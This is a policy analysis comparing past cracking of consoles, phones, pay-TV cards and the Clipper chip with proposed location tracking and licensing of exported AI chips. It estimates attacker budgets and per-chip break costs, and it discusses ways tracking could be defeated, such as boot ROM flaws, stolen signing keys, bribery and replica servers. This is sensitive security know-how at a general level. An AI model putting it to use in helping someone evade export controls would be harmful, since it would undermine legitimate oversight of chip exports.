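In February 2013 owners used evasi0n, a free and easy program, on nearly seven million devices in four days, according to iClarified's *Evasi0n Jailbreaks Nearly 7 Million Devices in 4 Days* (2013). By comparison, the bribery scheme at AT&T took five years to unlock 1.9 million phones. By early March, Cydia had been used on 14 million devices running that year's version of Apple's software and on 23 million running any version within the past month, according to iClarified's *Over 14 Million Unique Devices Have Now Been Jailbroken With Evasi0n* (2013).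 Apple had sold about 500 million such devices by then, so Cydia was active on just under 5% of all those sold and on a larger share of those still in use.

Security companies later found far fewer altered devices. A 2016 Skycure report, cited in SANS's *Twelve Word Tuesday* (2017), put the share of Apple devices that were jailbroken at 0.56%. Kawamoto's *Study* (2017) reports that Lookout, which had data from more than 100 million phones, found that 0.1% of iPhones and 0.5% of Android phones in workplaces had been altered. Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) gives figures of 0.04% for Apple devices and 0.25% for Android devices among the company's customers.

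| Devices | Year | Share altered | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wii | 2010 | 1.4% | Homebrew Channel users only |
| Apple mobile devices | 2010 | 6–12% | Devices with Cydia |
| Apple mobile devices | 2016 | 0.56% | Skycure's data |
| iPhones | 2017 | 0.1% | Workplace phones |
| Android phones | 2017 | 0.5% | Workplace phones |
| Apple mobile devices | 2025 | 0.04% | Zimperium's customers |
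| Android phones | 2025 | 0.25% | Zimperium's customers |

These counts cover different groups of people, so the fall from 6% to 0.04% overstates the change. An employee is less likely to alter a phone that his employer monitors, and some of the tools hide from the software that looks for them. But the rate probably did fall. Zimperium says this is because phones now offer more ways to customise them, so fewer owners feel restricted, and because they are harder to break into.

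Since 2019 hackers have had a permanent boot ROM flaw, called checkm8, that affects most iPhones up to the iPhone X. Few owners of these phones use it, probably because a jailbroken iPhone now offers little that an ordinary one lacks.

The low shares therefore depend on what owners stand to gain. Most Wii and iPhone owners had no use for an altered device, but a buyer with a thousand smuggled chips would have the same reason to alter every one.

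## How a state differs from hobbyist crackers

Most people who broke into consoles and phones paid for the work themselves or hoped to sell the result to other owners. A buyer with a thousand smuggled chips may have a government's backing. Governments attack locked devices too, but they rarely publish what they find, so evidence of these attacks comes from lawsuits, leaks and a few captures that became public.

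### How engineers grade attackers

In 1991 IBM published a scale that sorts attackers into three classes, alongside a security module it sold to banks. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020), describes the classes.

- **Class 1, clever outsiders**, are intelligent but know little about the system and have modest equipment. They usually exploit a weakness that already exists.
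- **Class 2, knowledgeable insiders**, have specialist training, good instruments and possible access to most of the system.
- **Class 3, funded organisations**, can assemble teams of specialists with the best tools, and may recruit people from class 2.

Anderson considers the scale a little dated because outsiders now rent class 3 equipment. Class 3 now includes commercial competitors and university teams as well as national laboratories.

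RAND, an American research organisation, grades operations rather than people. Its scale first appeared in its 2024 report on protecting AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, in which OC stands for operational capacity.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
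|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run only a handful at OC5. A chip that takes an OC5 operation to defeat may therefore be safe if the state has more important targets. No public evidence shows how highly any government would rank faking the location of AI chips.

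The scale also assumes that people, time and money increase together, which RAND admits is a simplification. Hobbyists often don't fit it. Huang needed three weeks and about $50 a board to get the first Xbox's key, which puts him near OC2. Gaasedelen reportedly spent years on the Xbox One, as an OC5 operation might, but without its staff or budget.

### Money, laboratories and suppliers

The American defence department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND, which also cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. Those sums cover far more than attacks on hardware, but a project that would bankrupt a group of hobbyists would still be a small item in either budget.

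Laboratory equipment separates the two groups less than one might expect. A focused ion beam workstation can cut and rebuild the wiring inside a chip, and Anderson writes that anyone can rent one for about $100 an hour, because many university laboratories have them. Chinese companies charge about 30 cents a gate to reconstruct a chip's circuits. For a typical smartcard, with about 100,000 gates, that comes to

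100,000 × $0.30 = $30,000

The scarce resource is skilled people, and a state can employ them for decades.

An AI chip is harder to study than a smartcard. Most smartcards in 2019 had features about 90 nanometres wide, while Nvidia's H100 comes from one of the most advanced production lines in the world and has 80 billion transistors. An attacker needs to study only the small part that protects the signing key, but finding it may be difficult because, as Anderson points out, security circuits in a large chip can be hidden among billions of other transistors. A government with its own chip industry has the instruments and engineers for this search, which a hobbyist probably lacks.

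Good laboratories sometimes fail to break secure hardware. Between 2000 and 2005 Anderson and his students attacked the IBM 4758, a security processor wrapped in a membrane that detected cutting, and never found a way through its hardware. They instead extracted keys through badly designed commands in the banking software that most customers ran on it. A university group has far fewer resources than a state, but this rare published account of a failed attack suggests that a carefully built enclosure can stop skilled attackers as well as amateurs.

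A state can also try to steal secret keys from the supplier, which would avoid having to open each chip. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ hacked Gemalto, a SIM card maker, at the stage where it loads a secret key into each card. Anderson says the agency got the keys of millions of SIMs. Gemalto said in 2015 that intelligence agencies had probably attacked it, but denied that they could have stolen keys on a large scale.

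Legal immunity changes who is willing to do the work. Sony sued Hotz, Norway prosecuted Johansen, and Hong Kong arrested Fahd at America's request. Engineers in a government laboratory face no such risk at home. They also draw a salary in years when nothing works, so a project can continue after volunteers would have given up.

Hobbyists usually want credit for a discovery, while a state wants to keep using it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-funded states had never become public. The time consoles and phones survived before being hacked could therefore greatly overstate how long a device would last if an intelligence agency took an interest in it.

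### What hobbyists do better

Hobbyists are numerous and they share their results. Suppose that 200 people attack a console independently, and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

Real hobbyists tend to try similar ideas, so the true chance would be lower. But once one person publishes a method, everyone has it, including governments, which keep their own discoveries to themselves.

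Satellite television is a case where many people looked for flaws in the same protection. A broadcaster's signal covered most of Europe, but the broadcaster had usually bought film rights for only one or two countries and could not sell subscription cards elsewhere. In 1993 broadcasters encrypted *Star Trek*, which people across Europe had been watching on British channels. According to Anderson, nobody in Germany could buy it legally, so many computer science and engineering students there began looking for flaws in the cards. Ireland and Canada had no laws against selling forged cards, and hackers there sold them openly.

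AI chips are unlikely to attract many hobbyist crackers, since few students own a $30,000 processor or would risk ruining one. Hobbyists may still find flaws in Nvidia's gaming cards, and some of those flaws might also affect its data-centre chips.

A hobbyist's method does not have to be reliable. Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One worked about once in 10,000 tries, which is acceptable for someone who can leave a machine restarting itself overnight. But to train AI models, a state needs thousands of chips that work together for months.

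### Canal+, NDS and the Haifa laboratory

By the late 1990s pay-TV companies had blocked the easy attacks, and some pirates were hiring commercial laboratories. "Hacking a smart card is not a garage activity any more", Neil Barrett, a British security expert, said in Dawn's *Media giants fight over cable theft charges*. The best-known dispute of that period involved two companies rather than a state, but it shows what a class 3 attacker can do.

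Canal+, a French pay-TV group, made its own smartcards. NDS, owned mostly by Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, made cards for rival broadcasters. On 26 March 1999 a Canadian hacker, Allen Menard, posted a file called Secarom.zip on his website, DR7.com, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (2002). Canal+ said the file contained the code from its cards. Late that year cheap counterfeit cards flooded Italy. *Satellite Espionage?* (Leonard, 2003) reports that Telepiu, Canal+'s Italian service, lost $187 million in 1999 and $255 million in 2000.

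Canal+ sued NDS in California in March 2002, estimating the damage at more than $1 billion, according to Next TV's *Canal Plus*. It alleged that NDS had extracted the code at a laboratory in Haifa, Israel, and arranged for its publication. Its main witness was Oliver Kömmerling, a hacker who had set up the laboratory in 1996 and later fell out with NDS. In a sworn statement, he said he had taught NDS how to extract the code. Anderson credits him with a technique for reading a smartcard's entire memory, including the spare keys that broadcasters had been storing there to activate when pirates broke the current ones.

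NDS denied the accusation. It said pirates had broken the card without help in 1998, and that Canal+ also took its rivals' cards apart, according to Next TV's *Canal Plus, NDS interact with legal system*. No court decided who was right. Canal+'s parent company, Vivendi, was $19 billion in debt and sold Telepiu to News Corporation. The sale ended the lawsuit, and Canal+ agreed to a dismissal that barred it from suing again, according to TV Technology's *Canal+ litigation against NDS terminated*.

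EchoStar, an American satellite broadcaster, took a similar case to a jury in 2008. Witnesses testified that NDS's engineers in Haifa had reverse-engineered satellite TV cards, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. EchoStar had replaced more than nine million cards and reportedly wanted up to $1 billion, but the jury awarded it $1,500 for a single incident (Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008)). Both companies claimed victory, but an appeals court later named NDS the only winning party, and in January 2012 the Supreme Court declined to hear EchoStar's challenge (Advanced Television's *Supreme Court win for NDS* (2012)).

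The testimony is good evidence that a well-funded company could read its competitors' cards. The claim that NDS passed the results to pirates remains unproven. If NDS did, its laboratory needed to break the card only once, and thousands of counterfeiters then used the result.

### The FBI's locked iPhone

In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone 5c used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, two months earlier. Guessing the PIN was risky because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. Apple fought the order, and on 28 March the FBI announced that it had got in with outside help. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said that the FBI had paid $900,000 for the help.

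Accounts differ on who sold the method. Anderson names Cellebrite, an Israeli forensics company, and says it was using checkm8, the boot ROM flaw that became public in 2019. In April 2021 the Washington Post named a small Australian company, Azimuth Security, and described a different flaw, in code that Apple had taken from the software maker Mozilla. The Post's account is probably the better one because it is later and more detailed. According to the Post, Mozilla fixed the flaw soon afterwards in a routine update, and the method the FBI had bought stopped working on updated phones.

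Some engineers had suggested a cheaper way in, by repeatedly restoring the phone's memory to its original state so that it forgot the wrong guesses. The FBI's director, James Comey, said this did not work. Sergei Skorobogatov, Anderson's colleague at Cambridge, had it working by August. He could make about six guesses before each reset, so a four-digit PIN needed at most

10,000 / 6 ≈ 1,667 resets

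His parts cost about $100, while the FBI paid $900,000. But he had months to work and could ruin several phones while he practised. The FBI had one phone and could not risk a mistake, which is why much of the money went toward speed and reliability.

Forensic companies make such methods cheaper by selling them to many police forces. In 2018 the American company Grayshift offered a device that could unlock 300 iPhones for $15,000, or $50 a phone. Apple responded that summer by making iPhones block data transfer through the charging port if they had not been unlocked for an hour. Cellebrite documents from April 2024, leaked to the news site 404 Media, showed that the company could not open most iPhones running the latest software. Its customers are in effect paying for continuing research, because each method eventually stops working.

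Companies such as Cellebrite sell their skills to governments that have no laboratory. They can also refuse customers, and Cellebrite said in 2020 that it would stop selling to China. A Chinese agency trying to break an American chip would have to rely on its own laboratories or on less visible sellers.

### A captured ship and a bribed sailor

In January 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, along with cipher machines and manuals that the crew had not had time to destroy. The machines were useless without the right keys, which changed regularly, so to limit the damage the US Navy replaced the keys that the ship had been carrying.

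However, John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union a few months earlier. He later recruited relatives and a friend, and the ring operated until his arrest in 1985. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected that year, said the Soviets had decrypted more than a million messages with the ring's help. Walker also sold technical manuals, so it is hard to say how much the captured machines added.

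According to Anderson, the Walker case led engineers to aim "to reduce the street value of key material to zero". They used devices that will not release their keys, or that show visible damage if someone has extracted them. An AI chip with its own signing key follows the same principle, but a state could still look for an insider like Walker where the keys are made.

### The cost per chip

The calculation behind the Xbox One's $600 target works for a state too. Let *F* be the fixed cost of finding a break, *N* the number of chips it will be used on, and *v* the cost of the work on each chip:

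cost per chip = F / N + v

Suppose a state spends $50 million on a break and uses it on 100,000 chips, with no further work on each. All these figures are invented, and $50 million falls between RAND's OC4 and OC5 budgets. The cost is

$50,000,000 / 100,000 = $500

which is under 2% of the price of a $30,000 chip. To add 10% to the price of each chip, the designers would have to make the break cost $300 million.

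The result changes a lot under other assumptions. In the last two rows of this table, each chip needs 40 hours on a machine that rents for $100 an hour.

| Situation | *N* | *v* | Cost per chip | Share of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100,000 | $0 | $500 | 1.7% |
| Small smuggler | 1,000 | $0 | $50,000 | 167% |
| Break works on one model in four | 25,000 | $0 | $2,000 | 6.7% |
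| Slow work on every chip | 100,000 | $4,000 | $4,500 | 15% |
| One model in four, and slow work | 25,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | 20% |

The small smuggler would never pay for the research himself, but he could use a method that someone else had published or sold.

A large *v* also limits how quickly a state can work. At 40 hours each, 100,000 chips need 4 million machine hours. A machine that never stops provides 8,760 hours a year, so the job would occupy about 460 machines for a year. The technicians would also ruin some chips. If they ruined one in twenty, the loss would average

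0.05 × $30,000 = $1,500 per chip

which is three times the whole cost in the starting example. Designers can raise *v* by giving each chip its own key, so that an attacker has to open every one. A flaw in the boot ROM, or a copy of the factory's keys, brings *v* back down to almost nothing.

Replacing the hardware makes *N* smaller. Pay-TV companies could do this by mailing subscribers new cards, as EchoStar did, because the cards were cheap. Nobody will replace a working $30,000 processor for that reason, but Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two and can fix known flaws each time. A state would then have to pay part of *F* again for each generation, although the older chips it had altered would stay altered.

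The formula probably overstates what a state would pay for a single project. RAND notes that states develop methods and equipment once and use them many times, so the extra cost of one more attack is far below the full cost. If the laboratory already existed for military work and the chip project needed only another $10 million, the cost in the starting example would fall to $100 a chip. This is one reason O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that protections built into AI chips may have to resist attackers up to the level of states.

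The formula also leaves out the need for secrecy, which would make a state less willing to use a break widely. A way past Nvidia's security might let an intelligence agency into data centres around the world. The agency might prefer to save it for spying, because using it on 100,000 smuggled chips would mean teaching it to many technicians and giving Nvidia more chances to notice.

### Smuggling, bribery and renting

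A state would not spend $50 million on a laboratory method if it could get the same computing power more cheaply. It could buy smuggled chips and ignore the location checks, accepting that investigators might eventually trace the seller. It could rent chips in another country, as INF Tech did in Jakarta. Some Chinese companies can also buy chips under American licences.

Bribery can also be cheaper than the laboratory method. At $500 a chip, the laboratory method costs $1 million for a data centre with 2,000 chips, so a state would save money by paying any smaller bribe to someone who can falsify the data centre's inventory. Fahd's bribes to AT&T's staff cost about 50 cents a phone, though a data-centre manager would want far more to break American export law.

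In a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security experts consistently ranked human intelligence, the use of people to get secrets, as the most serious threat. That study was about research ideas, which an employee can leak from memory. A chip's signing key is different, because a good design never shows it to any employee. Bribes are therefore more likely to go to the people who keep the records than to the engineers who designed the chip.

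Hardware security can still be worth the money, because the cheap ways around it have limited capacity and carry their own risks. A state that relies on bribes has to pay someone at every site, and one confession can expose the whole scheme, as happened to Walker after his former wife reported him. The owner of rented chips can cut off the customer, and an army would be reluctant to run secret work on computers in another country. Smugglers who deal in small lots would struggle to supply a cluster of 100,000 identical chips.

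A state may also pay for the laboratory long before it needs the result. Finding a break can take years, while a government can close a rental market with a single rule. If Chinese planners expect the cheap routes to close, they have reason to start the expensive search for a break now, and Nvidia would probably not find out until they used it.

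## What the cases imply for tracking AI chips

Under the Chip Security Act, a smuggled AI chip would keep working, so a data centre in China would gain little by faking its location. Hacking a locked console, by contrast, lets its owner play copied games. If Congress later required chips to stop working without permission, data centres would have a similar reason to hack them, so these cases are a closer precedent for that kind of rule than for the Act.

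### Six points of comparison

| Case | Needs contact with the maker? | What the control does | Does one break serve every unit? | How fast owners replace the hardware | What a break gains | Failure the rule-maker can accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD player | No | Stops playback | Yes, within a model | Over many years | Cheaper or earlier films | A lot |
| Games console | Only for online play | Stops copied games | Often | Every 5 to 8 years | About $60 a game | Some, mostly late in the console's life |
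| iPhone with a SIM lock | At activation | Stops other carriers' cards | Rarely since 2012 | Every few years | A phone that works anywhere | Some |
| Netflix account | Always | Refuses foreign titles | No | Not relevant | Another country's films | A lot |
| Betting account | For every bet | Refuses the bet | No | Not relevant | A bet from the wrong state | Very little |
| Stolen farm machine | Once, to receive the lock order | Stops the engine | Unknown | Over decades | A combine worth $300,000 | Some |
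| Starlink terminal | Always | Cuts the connection | No | Not relevant | A battlefield link | Very little |
| AI chip under the Act | No | Reveals a missing chip | Depends on the flaw | New models every year or two, but old ones stay in use | Cover for the seller | Small leaks, but not large clusters |

Unlike a Starlink terminal, an AI chip works without a connection to its maker, so a server can only detect that the chip has stopped reporting. But some buyers are careless about hiding restricted chips. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which American rules bar from China, in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava found them through monitoring software that outsiders can often reach over the internet, but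 could not tell where the chips were.

The Act reveals smuggling but doesn't stop it, so people have to impose any penalty. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a customer whose chips go missing, much as Microsoft banned modified consoles from its online service. This would deter a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not a shell company that closes after one shipment. A chip's failure to respond is also weak evidence of smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that timing checks show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Some data centres also have no outside connection.

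Suppose a register lists a million chips, smugglers have taken 2% of them, and 5% of the honest ones fail to answer any given check. The honest chips then produce 49,000 silences and the smuggled ones 20,000, so the share of silent chips that are smuggled is

20,000 / (20,000 + 49,000) = 29%

If legitimate chips miss checks at random, only 2,450 of them will miss two in a row, and the smuggled share of the chips that do rises to 89%. But a chip in storage will miss every check for months, so the register has to record which chips are in storage, and a smuggler could try to get his chips listed as stored.

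The damage from a single break depends on where the flaw is. *A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, argues that a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips separately, because each has its own key. That protection fails if the flaw is in the boot ROM, as it was in the Nvidia chip inside the first Nintendo Switch. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key, so an attacker would have no key to extract. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests, but nobody has shown that it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips, or against an owner trying to fool it.

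Nvidia's frequent new models only partly limit the damage from a hack, because buyers keep the old chips. Servers with the five-year-old A100 have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware, so a hack that works on an old model can stay valuable for years. Nvidia's monitoring tool can confirm a chip's identity only on the two newest generations, and many of the chips already abroad are older.

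A faked reply would mainly benefit the seller who had to account for the chips. A state might still pay for the fake, at perhaps a few hundred dollars a chip, to protect a supplier it wanted to use again. But it would be paying for future shipments, which other suppliers may provide for less.

Tracking failures matter most when they involve large numbers of chips. If smugglers diverted 1.4% of ten million chips, the same share as the Wiis that ran the Homebrew Channel, they would have 140,000, enough for a very large cluster. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion was "a drop in the bucket", citing less than half of one percent in recent court cases. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled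 with our chips in it".

The Act's drafters did not expect perfect verification. The House committee's text, quoted by Rehman, asks for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings.

### Phones, Find My and the Clipper chip

Supporters of controls inside chips often point to consumer devices. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, noted that security features on the iPhone's chip already block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses similar features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The report also conceded that companies don't usually design commercial security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to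 the hardware. Its examples therefore show that the component technologies exist, but not whether they would withstand an attack by a state.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares chip tracking to Apple's Find My, which locates lost phones and headphones. Find My works because the owner wants the device found, but a smuggler wants a chip to stay hidden. The comparison fits honest buyers better. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China, so that owners who could not do so would attract attention.

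China's government saw the same technology as a threat. On 31 July 2025 its cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features, and in August published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Nvidia accepted optional software that the user controls, but argued that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit.

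Nvidia then built its own location software, which TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes as an optional update that estimates location from communication delays. By November 2026 Nvidia was making its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States. These customers can still see what the software does, but they can no longer decline it and keep buying on the same terms. Nvidia's distinction between user-controlled software and a hardware backdoor still holds for shutdown, because the tool cannot switch off a chip, but it is weaker for tracking.

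Critics have also compared the Act to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Each call began with a block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call without a valid block.

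The government abandoned Clipper after a public backlash, but the chip also had a technical flaw. It checked the block with a checksum of only 16 bits. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts on average. The call then went through normally, and the police could not decrypt it. A modern signature is far too long to guess this way, so this flaw need not recur in chip tracking.

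In *Separating Fact From Fiction*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Act, answers the comparison by arguing that location checks need only a software update, cannot read a user's data, and would be run openly by companies instead of through a secret government programme. The point about data is the strongest, because Clipper existed to expose what people said, while a ping shows only that a chip is within some distance of a server.

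A check that needs no new hardware is easier to adopt and less like Clipper, but the Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that software is easier to fool than protections built into the chip. The claim about company control depends on how Commerce writes the rule. The Center for AI Safety says that companies would keep the location data unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Nvidia has promised to provide location data for government audits but has not said whether it will share any outside those audits, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

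The Center for AI Safety also overstates the Act's protection when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that the Act does not require them, so it would not stop a later law from requiring them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the requirements are untested is weaker now that customers are using Fleet Intelligence, though no outsider has checked Nvidia's count of the GPUs the software covers. Trade groups want proof that the technology works at a global scale before it becomes compulsory, and the Center for AI Safety replies that nobody can supply that proof while the industry opposes deployment. Willing customers can only test whether the software runs, so someone would have to attack it to find out whether it resists fraud. CNAS suggested a public prize for finding security flaws in today's AI chips.

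Critics also doubt that a chip's location means much on its own. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. This is a sound objection to using location as the only test, but it is less persuasive against using location to find chips smuggled to Shenzhen, because data centres in Singapore would not explain why those chips are there.

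### Choosing among the methods

Only physical inspections and pings met all four of CSET's criteria, and the other methods failed mainly on security. For example, a buyer can stage a video, and inventory software may report whatever the buyer enters.

CSET recommended that BIS initially accept any method that meets the criteria. For routine use, CSET favours pings because they did better in its cost simulation, and it would use inspections only to follow up suspicious results.

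Pings locate a chip only roughly, even when nobody cheats. CSET estimates that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, while the Center for AI Safety gives a figure of about 50 miles. Either is precise enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but not two data centres in the same city. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked only to know which country each chip goes to, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The Tech Times report also warned that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed.

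Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be ready in about a year, and rated ten of them.

| Method | What it checks | Established? | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Partly | Low |
| On-site inspections | Location | Yes | High |
| Remote video inspections | Location | Partly | Medium |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Partly | Medium |
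| Short-notice requests to return chips | Location | No | High |
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | No | High |
| Stricter checks on customers' identity | User | Yes | Medium |
| Audits of those identity checks | User | Partly | Medium |
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Use | Partly | Low |
| Audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply | Use | No | Medium |

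The two studies agree on inspections and timing but seem to disagree about whether asking buyers to send chips back works. CSET found mail-in inspections insecure, while Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective. The short notice may explain the difference, since a buyer with weeks to prepare could bring a chip back from China.

Random requests are powerful because the buyer doesn't know which chips to keep. Suppose he has diverted a tenth of a large shipment and an auditor asks for 20 chips by serial number. The chance that at least one is missing is

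1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The buyer could still invent an excuse for one missing chip, and every request takes working chips out of service.

Inspections can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the smugglers allegedly put non-working replicas in place of the missing servers and attached serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A replica could not have signed a ping, and inspectors would have found that the replicas did not work if they had switched them on.

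Avellar and Grunewald suggest pinging chips continuously and using video or on-site checks when something looks wrong. They also propose that BIS accredit private auditors, because the agency has a small budget and outdated technology. No such accreditation exists yet. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would be too little even if Congress approved it.

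### Two conclusions that go too far

The record suggests that a determined attacker will probably find a way past any popular lock in time. But many breaks came late, stayed rare or were expensive to repeat, and a control can be worth having even if it only raises smugglers' costs. Tracking also doesn't need to resist attack as well as a lock does, because to defeat it without leaving a trace, a smuggler must supply a convincing reply for every chip, every time.

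The better reason to doubt tracking is that detecting a scheme may not stop it. Muhammad Fahd was still paying AT&T insiders years after the company detected his first scheme. Location checks would have the same problem if BIS received thousands of leads and had the staff to pursue only a few hundred, though it could still start with the largest groups of missing chips.

Phones show what a good design can achieve, but their security doesn't prove that AI chips can be secure too. Most phone owners have little reason to alter their phones, and they go back to the maker for updates. Those with a strong motive to break in, such as the FBI, have found a way.

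Fahd's bribes got SIM locks removed even though the phones' own security worked as designed, and chip tracking could fail the same way. A government that wants thousands of chips has more to gain than a phone thief, and it can both attack the chips in a laboratory and try to bribe staff. The record on phones is therefore good evidence that chip tracking could catch ordinary resellers, but not that it could resist an intelligence agency.

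### Disabling chips and licensing their use

Some proposals go beyond tracking. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes growing research into features for remotely disabling misused chips. In 2024, CNAS proposed a more routine version, in which every data-centre chip would need an operating licence, enforced by a protected security module on the chip.

1. The module checks that the chip's software is genuine and up to date.
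2. It looks for a current licence issued for that particular chip.
3. If either check fails, it blocks the chip from operating.
4. The owner renews the licence periodically with the manufacturer or a regulator, which can refuse if someone has smuggled the chip.

This would change the comparison on several points at once. The chip would need regular contact with its maker or a regulator, as a Starlink terminal does, and a smuggler could no longer ignore the check. But, as with a console, the smuggler would own the hardware that enforced the rule, and he would have far more reason to attack it. A licence that disabled 100,000 smuggled chips at $30,000 each would make a working break worth up to

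100,000 × $30,000 = $3 billion

A state could justify a very expensive laboratory project for that, but under the current Act it would be able to use the chips without one.

The licences in CNAS's design would force owners to install security fixes. Hackers kept consoles offline to avoid such fixes, but a chip that missed an update would stop working. The module's boot ROM still could not be fixed, as on the Xbox One. Forced updates can also damage hardware. Microsoft's 2009 update to the Xbox 360 ruined about one console in a thousand. At that rate, an update to 100,000 chips would destroy 100 of them, worth $3 million in total.

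The length of the licence also forces a choice. If it lasts 30 days and smugglers take a chip at a random point in that period, the chip works for another 15 days on average. Suppose the renewal service then fails for three days. If honest owners renew only at the last moment, the share of their chips that stop is

3 / 30 = 10%

A 90-day licence cuts the share to about 3%, but gives the smuggler an average of 45 days before it expires. Owners could avoid most of these stoppages by renewing early, if the rules allow it. Data centres without an outside connection would need another way to renew.

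The licence could also fail without a technical break. A shell company in Malaysia could falsely tell the regulator that its chips were still there and keep getting renewals, so a licence is of little use unless the issuer also verifies location. The issuer's employees would become targets for bribery, as carriers' employees did. An attacker who obtained the key that signs licences could approve every smuggled chip, much as anyone with Sony's key could sign software for the PlayStation 3.

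CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. As an interim step, it suggested chips that show permanent evidence of tampering, for places inspectors can visit occasionally. This feature adds no switch that someone could attack, and it would strengthen location checks before any government decides whether to require licences.

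Representative Foster's planned bill would require licences, and someone would have to verify a chip's licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has not published the bill's text, and its effect would depend on what "connect" means. If it means connecting to the internet, a smuggler could train models on an isolated cluster without a licence. If it means connecting to other chips, the rule would affect any large training run, since thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. A single chip could still work alone, so an honest owner whose licence lapsed would lose less than under a complete shutdown.

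Neither version would by itself have stopped INF Tech from renting chips in Jakarta, since the chips' Indonesian owner could have held valid licences. To block INF Tech, the licence would have to depend on who was using the chips, and the data centre would have to report its users truthfully.
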